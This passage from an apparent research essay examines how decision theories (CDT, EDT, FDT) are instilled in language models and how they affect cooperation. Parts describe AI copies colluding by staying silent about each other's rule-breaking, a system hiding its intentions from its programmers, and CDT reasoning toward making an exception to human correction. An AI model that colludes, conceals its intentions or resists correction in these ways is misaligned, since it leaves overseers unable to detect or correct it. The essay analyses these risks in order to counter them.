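The simplest precaution is to ask a model the attitude questions in DTBench before and after each stage of training. This can detect shifts smaller than Kimi's. If each changed answer were equally likely to move towards or away from CDT, six changes would all go in the same direction only about 3% of the time, so the test could detect a consistent shift in as few as 6 of the 130 questions. Smaller shifts could still build up over many training stages, so developers should also compare each version with the original model.

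A model's stated views don't always predict its behavior, so developers should also test it in games with the same payoffs against copies of itself and against strangers. Comparing the results helps distinguish concern for the other player from reasoning about correlated choices.

To find out what shifts a model's views towards CDT, a developer could train the same model on the same games, once with own-action credit and once with shared credit. If the shift appeared only with own-action credit, the credit rule would be the likely cause. If it appeared with both, the cause might be something in the games. Developers could then mix the two credit rules, or use one of the untested defences that the Kimi researchers proposed.

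Developers can also write down how they want a model to decide and train it on that text. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), Anthropic uses its document of principles in training to produce synthetic data and to rank the model's responses.

Oesterheld's result suggests that if a program ranks written responses by their likely consequences, its own decision theory will influence the model, because the program usually doesn't see what would happen if someone acted on them. A ranker that favours FDT could lead the model to favour it too, even if the principles never mention decision theory. Developers should therefore test which decision theory the ranker favours, as well as which one the model favours.

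### Anthropic's published specification

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. It doesn't explicitly discuss FDT, but parts of it bear on the choice of a decision theory. It generally favours good judgment over fixed decision procedures, because rules often fail in cases that nobody foresaw and because training a narrow behaviour can have broad effects on a model. For example, if Claude learned to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't serve the person, it might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about helping. A rule about copies could also have broad effects, as Kimi's training games did.

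Askell and colleagues accept firm rules in some circumstances, including when the lack of a firm commitment would give people a reason to manipulate the model. Blackmail is such a case, because people have less reason to threaten an agent if they expect it to refuse.

The document also tells Claude to think of its responses as policies, by imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choosing the best response for the whole group. This resembles FDT, but CDT often leads to the same choice. If one in 1,000 senders means harm and Claude can't tell which, the response with the best average result for the group also has the best expected result for any one message.

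The theories can recommend different actions when the senders react to the policy. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* discusses a user who claims to be a nurse and asks about overdoses. If Claude believes such claims, other people will find out and make them too. Suppose that helping a real nurse is worth 1 and helping an impostor is worth −10. With 1% impostors, answering is worth 0.89 on average, but if the policy of answering raises the share to 20%, it is worth −1.2. A model that judged each message by the current share would keep answering until enough impostors had arrived, while one that judged the policy would ask for better evidence from the start. The second approach is close to the commentary's advice to use a method that works even if users know it.

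Anthropic expects to revise Claude's constitution, but revisions may not fully replace earlier versions. *Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution* points out that the text and discussion of it will spread into the training data of later models, including those of other companies, and cannot be cleanly filtered out. The same would be true of a decision theory that a developer published and later regretted.

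### Should copies cooperate?

A developer who could install any decision theory would still have to decide whether copies should cooperate. Cooperation prevents losses when copies act for different people, as in the twin prisoner's dilemma. The same reasoning might help an AI system cooperate with people. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a system in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who know how it works and can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. Suppose they cooperate when they expect it to. With the payoffs used above, cooperating is then worth 0.8 to the system and defecting 0.2, so EDT recommends cooperating, while CDT recommends defecting. But EDT recommends cooperating only while the programmers' accuracy is above 75%, so a system that learned to hide its intentions could lead EDT to recommend defecting.

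But copies that cooperate could also collude against their overseers, as MacDermott and colleagues warn. Suppose two copies check each other's work, and each can report the other's rule-breaking or stay silent. If staying silent has the payoffs of cooperation and reporting has the payoffs of defection, CDT copies both report and the overseers learn about both offences, whereas EDT or FDT copies both stay silent and the overseers learn about neither.

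Overseers could reduce this problem without changing the agents' decision theory. If both copies received 1.5 for reporting each other, instead of 0, reporting would be the best choice under all three theories. Using a different model as the checker would weaken the correlation, and therefore the argument for silence. However, rewards work only if the agents want what the overseers offer.

CDT doesn't reliably prevent collusion either. In this example, CDT copies report each other because each cares only about its own payoff. If both wanted the same outcome, such as keeping their current values, they might both stay silent. CDT agents can also collude when they meet repeatedly and fear retaliation. Giving agents CDT therefore helps prevent collusion mainly when copies have conflicting interests and meet only once. It also makes them worse at keeping promises and resisting threats.

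In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine human oversight, even when Claude is confident that it is right. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes one of the document's arguments, that "adopting a policy of undermining human controls is unlikely to reflect good values" while people can't verify which AI systems they can trust. This is an argument about policies. If every system that was confident in its own values resisted correction, the systems with bad values would resist too. An FDT agent could accept this argument even if it thought that resisting would do good in its own case, as long as it believed that the other systems reason as it does. A CDT agent would consider only the effects of its own resistance, and might decide to make an exception.
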